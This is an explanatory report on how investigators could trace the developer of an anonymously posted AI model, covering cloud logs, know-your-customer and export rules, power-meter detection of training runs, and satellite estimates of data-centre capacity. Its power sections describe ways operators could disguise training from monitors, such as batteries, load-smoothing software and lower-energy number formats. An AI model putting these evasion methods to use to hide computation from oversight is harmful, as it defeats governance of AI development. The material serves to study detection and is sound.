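The best evidence of a run is the log of the scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs. A large run appears in the log as a job that uses hundreds of machines for weeks, with restarts when a machine fails. Some providers run the scheduler for their customers. Others rent out bare machines, and the customer installs its own scheduler. In that case the log is normally lost when the customer returns the machines and the provider wipes them.

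Traffic records can link a customer to a particular file. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. If a customer downloaded that amount a few days before an anonymous account posted a file of the same size, police would have a strong lead. A careful developer can avoid leaving this record by moving the weights on hard drives, as the Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia planned to do.

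The technical logs tend to disappear first. Amazon's CloudTrail service, which lists the actions taken in a customer's account, shows only the last 90 days by default. Microsoft's Azure activity log also covers 90 days, while Google Cloud keeps its log of administrators' actions for 400 days. These are the logs customers can see, and providers may keep internal ones for longer. Suppose the hospital model's developer trained it for two months and posted it three months after training ended, and the attack came four months after that. The run would have begun nine months before the attack, so the 90-day logs would no longer cover any of it, but the 400-day log would cover all of it.

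### Searching for a run

Suppose police estimate that the hospital model took 4.3 million Blackwell chip-hours to train, the figure Will DePue estimated for Kimi K3, and that the true number could be anywhere from half to twice that. The account posted the file on 1 June 2026. If the run lasted up to 90 days and ended no more than three months before the posting, police need records from 1 December 2025 to 31 May 2026.

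At the low end, 2.2 million chip-hours in 90 days would take about 1,000 chips. Police can therefore ask each provider which customers had at least 1,000 Blackwell chips during those months. The high end can't be used to rule out customers, because a customer may have bought far more computing than one run needed. The table shows the results for five hypothetical customers of one provider.

| Customer | Blackwells rented | Chip-hours in the period | Result |
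|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 600 for all six months | 2.6 million | Drop: 600 chips do only 1.3 million chip-hours in 90 days |
| Film studio | 2,000 for all six months, across ten sites | 8.7 million | Drop, unless the developer split the run between sites |
| Chatbot company | 4,000 for all six months | 17.5 million | Keep if 1,000 or more chips were not serving users |
| Research laboratory | 2,500 for 75 days | 4.5 million | Keep, and ask which model it trained |
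| Singaporean reseller | 2,048 for 90 days | 4.4 million | Keep, and ask who its customer was |

Billing records alone cannot settle the last three cases, because customers pay for reserved chips even when the chips are idle. Police would also need the job logs. The chatbot company's chips should be busiest when its users are awake, whereas a training run works at the same rate day and night. Power measurements can also show this difference. The laboratory may have published a model whose size accounts for its chip-hours. For the reseller, police have to repeat the search with a second company, which may be in another country.

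The law may not allow such a broad search. In the United States, police can obtain a customer's name, payment details and the dates and types of service with a subpoena. They need a court order for most other logs and a warrant for the customer's stored files. A subpoena normally concerns a known account, and a provider might well contest a demand for the details of every large customer. Police could narrow the request by asking the provider to apply the filters itself and name only the customers that pass.

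The search also fails if the developer owned its chips or rented from a provider that nobody asked for records. If the compute estimate is too high, the search can miss the developer, because a team that needed only 1.5 million chip-hours would not reach the 1,000-chip minimum over 90 days.

### Why providers don't know which model a customer trained

Most providers sell what the US Commerce Department calls infrastructure as a service. The provider supplies the machines, and the customer controls the operating system, storage and software on them. The provider can measure from outside how many chips a customer has, how heavily they are used and how much data moves between them, but the training program and the weights are inside the rented machines. Many customers encrypt their storage with keys that only they hold, so even with a warrant, investigators might get files that nobody at the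 provider can read.

Providers also have commercial reasons not to inspect what their customers run. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to companies whose models compete with their own. In *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024), Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubts that a French AI laboratory would want its American cloud provider to record what kinds of models it was developing. Fist suggests that trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that can prove facts about a computation without revealing the code, could reassure such customers. But a customer would have to use them during the training run, so police could not apply them afterwards.

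Billing data can indicate what a customer is using its chips for. Fist points out that a customer with 20,000 H100s on a fast network is probably not running an ordinary website. But a provider that knows a customer trained a large model between January and March can't tell from that alone which of the models published that summer it was. To identify the model, police need a checkpoint, a matching download or someone who worked on the run.

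### The argument for know-your-customer rules

Banks have to verify who their customers are, and some researchers proposed the same for cloud providers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for checks on customers who buy enough computing to train the most advanced models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) described four roles for providers: securing models, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. Fist argued for such rules because a ban on chip sales affects everyone in a country, whereas a cloud provider can distinguish between customers and cut off just one.

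Critics objected to the cost of checking customers, which depends on the threshold above which checks are required. Few customers rent thousands of chips, and a provider that has negotiated a contract worth millions of dollars already knows something about the customer. Checking every account would be much more expensive. The privacy objection is more serious when the provider must report what the customer is training, because the provider may be a competitor.

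Fist raised two further problems. The first is that anyone who can pay for a very large training run can also afford forged documents, shell companies and disguised internet addresses. But a shell company still has to pay its bills, and in the Houston smuggling case bank transfers led investigators beyond the company named on the order. The second is that customers can often switch to a foreign provider, and the United States then loses both their records and the power to cut them off. Fist therefore thought it could sometimes be better to keep such customers and watch them.

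### The American rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make developers report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Kimi K3 is estimated to have taken about a tenth of that, and DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth. A developer in hiding would not have reported even a run above the threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

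The order also told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report large training runs by foreign customers. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that combined this with the identity checks that a 2021 order from Trump's first term had called for. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), American providers would have had to:

- collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and the internet addresses it used, and find out who owned or controlled it;
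- keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it;
- make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same, and end the relationship within 30 days if a reseller did not fix known failures;
- report within 15 days when they knew that a foreign person was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

A report would have included the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's ultimate owner, which is almost exactly the information the hospital police are trying to reconstruct.

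The proposal did not cover American customers whose owners were all American, so it would not have given police any records about such a developer in California. It also left the technical definition of a reportable model for later. Most importantly, a provider had to report only what it had "knowledge" of. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, but a provider that cannot see inside its customers' machines could often deny even that. The rule would also have covered every foreign account, including free trials, so the cost objection is stronger against it than against Egan and Heim's scheme.

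The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted. Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. The bill would allow providers to report suspected misuse to the department voluntarily, so such reporting is probably not already compulsory.

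| Measure | Records it would create | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Developers' reports of runs above 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Customer-identification rule (2024) | Identity checks and reports of large foreign runs | Proposed, apparently never finalised |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Chip buyers' promises about cloud training | Never enforced; formally withdrawn in November 2026 |
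| Remote Access Security Act (2025) | Licences for remote use of controlled chips | Passed by the House, not law |
| Rule on chip sales to China (January 2026) | Lists of remote users | In force |
| Cloud Security Act (June 2026) | Voluntary reports of misuse | Introduced in the House |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Licences and checks on data centres' customers | In force since 19 November |

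Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act because, he told Congress, existing export controls covered physical shipments but let China use American technology through the cloud. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the House has passed the bill.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) directed cloud providers to ask customers from most countries whether they meant to export a powerful model trained on the provider's chips. Some foreign chip buyers would also have had to certify in writing that they would not rent out the chips for such training without permission.

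The January 2026 rule is narrower. It sets conditions for licensed chip sales to China, including that the buyer must use rigorous know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters must also give BIS lists of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. An investigator could use such a list to identify the companies that rent a legally exported chip in Shanghai, but smuggled chips have no licence and therefore no list.

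The US Treasury has permanently exempted American businesses from disclosing their true owners to the government (Sanneh, 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*). American investigators have therefore lost a tool that could have helped them identify shell companies. If a cloud customer turns out to be a company like Janford Realtor, the Tampa smugglers' front, police will have to find its owners from bank records and witnesses.

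### Chips rented abroad

For almost all of the period in which today's models were trained, Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips in other countries without a licence. A Malaysian data centre, for example, did not have to file a US form to rent chips to a Chinese customer. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley describes both opinions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

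According to press reports, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, arranged to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. If ByteDance could use all of them at once and as efficiently as a smaller cluster, they would supply Kimi K3's estimated 4.3 million chip-hours in five days. US officials have also accused Moonshot of using chips in Thailand. ABC News reports that Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, served Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Some of its chips may have done work for them without ever entering China.

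Chinese companies could also buy the chips through subsidiaries abroad. According to *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump administration officials worry that firms such as Alibaba legally bought Blackwell servers this way in most countries outside China. The loophole opened after the administration changed the export rules in May 2025. Companies headquartered in China still formally needed a licence, but officials did not consistently take a subsidiary's parent company into account. New guidance in June 2026 was meant to close the loophole, though many chips may already have moved by then.

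When a subsidiary buys hardware instead of renting computing power, no independent cloud provider has a customer list, and the usage logs belong to the suspect's own corporate group. But the seller's invoice names the subsidiary, and a company register in Singapore or Malaysia may name the parent.

Chinese ownership can also be hard to see in American companies. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported on 25 November that at least two Nvidia customers in California had Chinese owners. One is RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose. Its parent is Yuxing InfoTech, but Nvidia counts sales to RiCloud as domestic in its public filings, according to Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*. The other is Aivres, which sold the 32 racks to Indosat. Some of the chips were then sold or leased to companies in Southeast Asia, and the US government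 has accused neither firm of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips to two Chinese-owned California* (2026). In December, CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) reported on another Nvidia partner with Chinese ownership.

An investigator cannot drop a customer from the list just because its address is American, although none of this shows that a Chinese developer trained a model on these chips. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to look for foreign owners behind an American company.

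The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried a similar approach in a rule that extended its blacklist to companies owned by those already on it. It then suspended the rule for a year, and the suspension was set to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it (BIS, 2025).

### The new rule for foreign data centres

The remote-access rule of November 2026 reverses part of the 2009 position. Anyone who exports or resells advanced chips abroad now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to supply significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security also applies this requirement to data centres that take on such customers later. Centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export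 restrictions.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. A chip's score is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, while a B200 scores about 36,000. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s or 330 B200s.

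DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s were well above the limit. A developer that stayed just under it with 758 H800s could still pre-train a model like V3, but it would take almost five months instead of 54 days. A run like Kimi K3's on 333 B200s would take about a year and a half, so the rule should cover most large runs at a single provider. It also counts linked data centres that share work as one system together, but a developer could try to stay under the limit at each of several unrelated providers.

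The most useful effect for tracing is that data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. For example, a Malaysian operator will have reason to find out whether the Singaporean company renting its chips belongs to a firm in Shenzhen. If the police can get the operator's records, they could use them to find out the same thing.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. ByteDance runs one of the largest, so an operator would have to know whether ByteDance was using its chips for recommendations or for training a language model. Providers find this kind of difference hard to see. The rule also doesn't seem to cover Chinese-owned customers of data centres inside the United States, since it controls exports, re-exports and transfers within other countries.

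BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipments. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged, so operators may be reluctant to hand over old customer files that could incriminate them.

### Obtaining records from another country

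If the provider is in another country, police have several ways to get its records, and some are much faster than others.

The traditional way to get records from a foreign cloud provider is through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which two states agree to collect evidence for each other. The police send the request to their own justice ministry, which passes it to its counterpart abroad. Officials there check it against local law and, if necessary, ask a court to order the provider to comply. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average.

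Many of the technical logs would be gone by then, so police should first ask the provider to preserve them. An American provider must keep the data it has for 90 days after such a request, and for another 90 if the police ask again. Even 180 days is less than ten months, and a request can't recover logs that the provider deleted before the attack.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data that an American provider controls, even if it stores the data abroad. The United Kingdom and Australia have agreements with the United States that let their police send certain orders directly to American providers. Since August 2026, authorities in most EU countries have been able to order a provider in another member state to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. None of these arrangements lets police order records directly from a small Malaysian company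 that owns a few thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips.

The United States can also use export law as leverage. A foreign data centre that ignores a US request risks losing its supply of Nvidia chips, and under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter controls.

The Megaspeed investigation used several of these methods together. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to ABC News. The next month, its agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal case. Requesting records from an American supplier and then working with local police was evidently quick, but acting on the results was slow, and Megaspeed did not go on the trade blacklist until November 2026.

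China is the hardest place to get records from. Its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in the country to foreign courts or police without the government's approval. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia may be easier to trace than one that uses smuggled chips in Shanghai, because a Malaysian court can compel the operator to hand over its customer files. The police in the hospital case would still need Malaysia's cooperation, and unless they are American, their government could not press for it by threatening to withhold chips.

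## Data-centre energy records

A data centre's electricity supplier keeps records of how much power the site buys, even if the operator refuses to hand over its customer files. A large training run adds several megawatts to a site's demand for weeks. The run's power use also rises and falls in a regular rhythm that most other computing lacks, though only a meter that takes frequent readings can record it.

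### Why training has a rhythm

When thousands of chips train one model, they work in step. Each chip computes on its share of the data at close to full power, then pauses to exchange results with the others. No chip can start the next step until the slowest has finished, so power demand rises and falls across the whole cluster at once. When an H100 stops computing to communicate, its power draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a way to smooth the power supply of training racks. The chips also pause together while they save a checkpoint, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

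*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models the power demand of a whole AI data centre from published measurements. In the model, a training step takes about a second, computing fills 55% to 80% of it, and demand drops by about 30% while the chips exchange data. Real steps can take much longer. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports that the swings on large H100 training jobs repeat at intervals from one second to tens of seconds.

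Power use is much less regular during inference, which means running a finished model for its users, than during training, because the servers add and remove users' requests at every step. In cloud data centres, training comes within about 3% of the equipment's maximum power because all the chips peak together, while inference stays about 21% below it, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026).

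### Detecting the rhythm with a facility meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a single power meter at the edge of a data centre could reveal hidden training. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one with Ko and Zhu's model. In each simulated record, one job takes 90% of the AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The main job is either training or inference, and the detector has to identify which from five minutes of readings.

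The rhythm of a real run drifts, because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow every step for anything from seconds to hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency loses the signal when this happens. Kimpson and colleagues instead borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as it moves:

1. Cut the five-minute record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
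2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, in intervals of one sixteenth of a cycle. The contrast of a frequency is the logarithm of its strength relative to the frame's median.
3. Find the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, that has the highest score.
4. Raise an alarm if that score exceeds a threshold.

The score of a path is:

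- score = (total contrast − number of frequency intervals moved) ÷ number of frames

Suppose a record has three frames, and the rhythm moves up by one frequency interval from each frame to the next. The contrast is 3 at the rhythm's frequency and 0 at every other frequency. A path that stays at one of the rhythm's frequencies matches it in one frame and scores 3 ÷ 3 = 1. The path that follows the rhythm has a total contrast of 9, loses 2 for moving twice, and scores 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3. In a record without a rhythm, a path can add up only random fluctuations, and every jump between them lowers its score.

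The team set the threshold so that only 1% of the records without a main training run triggered an alarm. The tracker then detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even when their rhythm drifted far. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of runs with moderate drift.

A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. It fell to 32% when the meter averaged each reading over a full second, because a one-second average of a one-second rhythm is nearly constant. A meter that filters out faster fluctuations before taking readings would need about 3.4 readings a second.

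### Runs that try to hide

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways an operator who knows the detector could disguise a training run. Most failed, and several slowed training a great deal. The strongest hid training in up to 73% of five-minute records, but a run lasts for weeks, so the meter can collect many records. Acting on any single alarm would not work, because a day has 288 five-minute periods and an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day at the 1% rate. The team used a test that accumulates evidence from one period to the next, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for the whole run. It caught 44% of the disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have stayed hidden however long the meter ran. Counting the alarms over a fixed time kept false alarms about as rare but caught fewer runs.

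When the team trained a small model with 30 million parameters, that disguise increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93%, or by 81% after they tuned the settings for it. If the increase is similar for large models, hiding a run this way would roughly double its electricity use and cloud bill. An estimate based on the weight file would then be about half the true figure.

The main limitation is that all the power data are synthetic. Ko and Zhu could not check their training model in detail against a real facility, because operators keep such measurements private. Ko and Zhu had no model of inference, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote one, but they have not compared it with real measurements. The false-alarm rate depends on that model being realistic.

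The tracker also detects periodic loads, whatever their cause. The team tested three detection rules on five non-training loads, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle and a chatbot that received requests at regular intervals. Every rule classified at least 97% of each load's records as training. An alarm therefore justifies a closer look at a site but would be weak evidence in court.

The tracker looks for training steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it would miss the slowest of the H100 jobs unless the verifier extended the search. It also does not cover training in which the chips are not synchronised.

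Energy storage is the most serious gap that the team describes. A battery between the chips and the meter can charge during the pauses and discharge during the computing, so that the meter records a flat load. Operators already have reasons to smooth the load, because large swings can damage equipment and destabilise the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that the cluster's engineers removed the training pulses completely with software that makes the chips draw extra power to even out the load. A meter between the battery and the chips would still record the swings, but it would not help against software that runs on the chips.

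### Measurements closer to the chip

Other researchers have tried workload classification on real hardware, using measurements to tell what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip. They recorded five-second samples of 17 language models in training and inference, and of 25 kinds of non-AI work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip.

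| Study | What it measured | Readings per second | Without disguise | Hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one H200 | 10 million | 97% accuracy | 48% to 88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in measurements of nine types of chip | 1 | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a simulated data centre | 20 | At least 96% detected | 87% of runs detected within a day |

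These figures are not directly comparable. Gargiulo and Kulp separated training from inference and from non-AI work, and tested their classifier on models it had not seen. The 43% to 87% in the second row comes from a severe test in which the person hiding the run had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of it. That result matters more for tracing because any large run uses many chips.

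Near the chip, the clearest sign of training is a brief drop in power at the end of a step, when the chip updates the weights. The power drops because memory speed limits the update. The added rule in the first row checks for this drop.

Each method has a weakness that a facility meter avoids. The probe has to be on the cable during the run, so someone needs access to the server. The built-in measurements pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could replace them with measurements recorded during innocent work.

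Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, compared GPU supply current with reference recordings of the work that the operator had declared. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. But if the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors made the reference recording, the method could later miss training without any sign of a fault. It also needs a reference recording, which police who arrive after a run do not have.

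### What the archives keep

Investigators in the hospital case would be requesting data on a training run that ended months ago. Several organisations may have recorded the site's power use for their own purposes, at very different intervals.

| Record | Typical interval | How long it typically lasts | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly electricity bill | One month | Years | Total energy and highest demand |
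| Utility's billing meter | 15, 30 or 60 minutes | Often years | Start and end of a run, day and night pattern |
| Grid control room | A few seconds | Depends on the utility | The same, plus very slow rhythms |
| High-speed grid recorder | 1/60 to 1/30 of a second | Ten days under the US standard, sometimes much longer | The training rhythm |
| Data centre's own power monitoring | Seconds to minutes | Operator's choice | Power for each room, rack or tenant |
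| Chips' built-in measurements | Often 30 seconds | Often weeks | Power and activity of each chip |

The last row reflects common default settings, which an operator can change. Nvidia's standard tool for passing chip measurements to monitoring software takes a reading every 30 seconds, and Prometheus, a popular monitoring program, deletes data after 15 days. Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier for one reading a second, so it would not work with 30-second readings without changes.

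Ordinary billing data, recorded every 15 minutes, should preserve a training run's total energy use but not its second-by-second changes in power. For example, the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 had a combined rated power of about 1.4 megawatts. If their demand fell 30% below that level for a third of every second, it would average about 1.3 megawatts. Each 15-minute reading would cover 900 of these cycles and would match the reading from a steady 1.3-megawatt load.

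But billing data preserve more than total energy use. DeepSeek's 54-day run would have produced 5,184 quarter-hour readings, which would show when demand rose and fell and whether failures interrupted the run. They would also show whether the load stayed flat day and night, a pattern consistent with training but also with cryptocurrency mining or a large batch of offline inference.

The rhythm usually disappears from energy records, but high-speed grid recorders can preserve it. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, describes power swings that engineers at Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia, noticed after an outage. The swings looked like instability, but a year of data showed that they came from a data centre's ordinary work cycle, which repeated about every 2.5 seconds. This is the best evidence so far that a utility can find such a rhythm in old records.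 Dominion's recorders take 30 to 60 readings a second, at least 15 times the minimum rate that Kimpson and colleagues found.

Even so, a recorder on the grid may measure the combined demand of several sites, and equipment can cause oscillations of its own. Dominion also recorded an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles per second that lasted two hours. A data centre's owner confirmed that the site's backup-power units had caused it.

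A rhythm in the archive would be most useful if police also had a suspect's training logs, which normally record the time of every step. A log with 2.5-second steps would fit Dominion's record, but so would the logs of many other runs. Drift in the step time makes the rhythm harder to detect, but it would help distinguish these runs, because two unrelated runs are very unlikely to slow down and speed up at the same moments for weeks.

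Few organisations keep fast readings because utilities don't need them for billing. Storage costs are not the reason, since a meter that took two readings a second would produce 63 million a year, or about 250 megabytes at four bytes each. More organisations may start keeping them, because some utilities now restrict how much a large site's demand can swing. According to Cheerla, Southern Company, a utility in the south-eastern United States, allows swings of up to 10 megawatts at frequencies from 0.1 to 5 cycles per second. Checking this takes a meter fast enough to record the training rhythm. But the limit also gives the largest sites a reason to smooth their demand, which would remove the evidence. A run of DeepSeek-V3's size would comply without smoothing, since its chips' total demand could not swing by more than 1.4 megawatts.

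### Whether a run stands out in the total

An H100 is rated at 700 watts, according to *EnergAIzer* (2026). At that power, DeepSeek-V3's 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training would use about 1.9 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone, or 3.7 with servers, cooling and other overheads. The site would use about 2.1 gigawatt-hours on the run in a 30-day month. A run like Kimi K3's, with 4.3 million Blackwell chip-hours over 75 days, would use about 4.1 gigawatt-hours a month at 1.2 kilowatts per chip and with similar overheads.

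| Site's average demand | Site's monthly total | Share of a V3-sized run | Share of a K3-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | 3.6 GWh | 57% | Too large for the site |
| 30 MW | 22 GWh | 10% | 19% |
| 100 MW | 72 GWh | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| 300 MW | 216 GWh | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 2,000 MW | 1,440 GWh | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A V3-sized run would be obvious in the electricity bill of a five-megawatt site but would not stand out in that of a large one. A 100-megawatt site uses 2.4 gigawatt-hours more in a 31-day month than in a 30-day one, which is more than the run adds. AI training campuses now range from 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026).

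Even at a small site, the run might not change the total on the electricity bill, because the chips may have been busy with other customers' jobs before and after it. Idle chips also use electricity, so the rise at the start of a run is smaller than the table suggests.

Total energy use also gives only a rough indication of how much computing took place. At an H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations would have taken about 0.65 gigawatt-hours for the chips. That is a third of the estimate above, because real chips spend much of their time waiting. Baker and colleagues list predicting the power use of a given workload on a given cluster as an unsolved research problem.

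The uncertainty grows if the operator is trying to hide something. A companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), measured the energy that an Nvidia A100 used per operation. It varied about 25-fold, from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format and partly on the data. An operator can therefore run the declared work with less energy per operation and use the energy saved for hidden work.

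The team expressed the computing that could stay hidden as a share of the chip's capacity over the same time. In a test with matched energy totals, they hid 41%. Their theoretical upper limit is 116%, which exceeds 100% because hidden work in a simpler number format runs faster than the declared work. The limit fell to 5.9% only when they assumed that inspectors could re-run the declared work, knew the chip's operating speed and could rule out most kinds of hidden computing, advantages that police reading an old electricity bill don't have.

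Energy totals are better for ruling out claims than for confirming them. A site whose highest demand never reached one megawatt could not have run DeepSeek's 2,048 chips at full power. The same reasoning can test claims about where chips are. If Megaspeed's 50,000 or so uncatalogued chips were H100s running at full power in its data centres, they would have added about 70 megawatts to its electricity demand, which its bills would show. Chips still in their boxes would use no electricity, so a low bill would not prove smuggling.

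A data centre's electricity bill names whoever has the contract with the utility, often the building's owner. Many data centres rent space to several companies that bring their own servers, and the owners usually meter each tenant's electricity to charge for it. These meter readings could link several megawatts to one company for particular weeks. In the United States, police can usually get a customer's electricity records with a subpoena, and have long used such records to look for indoor cannabis farms.

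Utilities could also help governments that have lost track of the chips, as Malaysia's government says it has. Nearly every data centre in Peninsular Malaysia needs a connection from one company, Tenaga Nasional. The government could ask Tenaga Nasional for a list of customers whose demand had risen by several megawatts, even without knowing who had imported the chips.

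## Satellite images and building permits

Anyone can buy a satellite image of a data centre, whereas police need a utility's cooperation to see its meter readings. Builders also have to file documents with local authorities, and many of these are public. Epoch AI's database combines the images and documents, and now covers 96 large AI sites. At the best-documented sites, analysts can work out roughly when each building started running and how many chips it holds. But a model like Kimi K3 may have needed only 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, far fewer than the margin of error in the chip estimate for one large building.

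### From cooling units to chips

From above, a large AI data centre looks like a warehouse with extra machinery around it. Analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide by a trained image analyst, explains how to avoid common mistakes. A big building with only trucks and loading bays at its edges is probably a warehouse. Generators and air-cooled chillers are both rectangular boxes in rows, but only the chillers have fans on top. The lack of a visible substation is weak evidence against a data centre in China or the United Arab Emirates, where operators often put substations indoors.

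Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres wide, which is enough to date land clearing and new roofs. Identifying generators requires pixels of 50 centimetres or less, and counting the fans on a chiller requires pixels of about 30 centimetres. Images that sharp come from commercial companies and can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each.

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the amount of cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can use. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI built a model that estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space and the number and size of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

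- IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

IT power is the power the computing equipment uses, excluding cooling and lighting. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies. The 1.74 covers the rest of each server and the network, and comes from the specifications of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack.

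One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives the towers a combined cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which is about 212 megawatts at the industry's standard conversion. Cooling capacity lies somewhere between a site's IT power and its total power, and Epoch AI assumes that Google's total power is 1.2 times its IT power. The building's computers could therefore use between 175 and 210 megawatts.

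Most estimates are less exact. A cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model gives, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's result with another figure, such as a known number of chips, the result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit some of these reference values, so it may be less accurate on new sites. Another analysis suggested that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

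Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.

### Abilene, building by building

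The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates them as follows.

| Date | Evidence | Buildings running | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| 28 June 2025 | Building 1 nearly finished, with chillers in place | 0 | 0 |
| 26 September 2025 | Cars parked neatly at Building 1, construction machinery still at Building 2 | 1 | 103 MW |
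| 24 December 2025 | Completion date for Building 2 in a Texas state filing, consistent with images | 2 | 206 MW |
| 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March; Oracle's statement in April implied that they weren't yet running | 4 | 412 MW |
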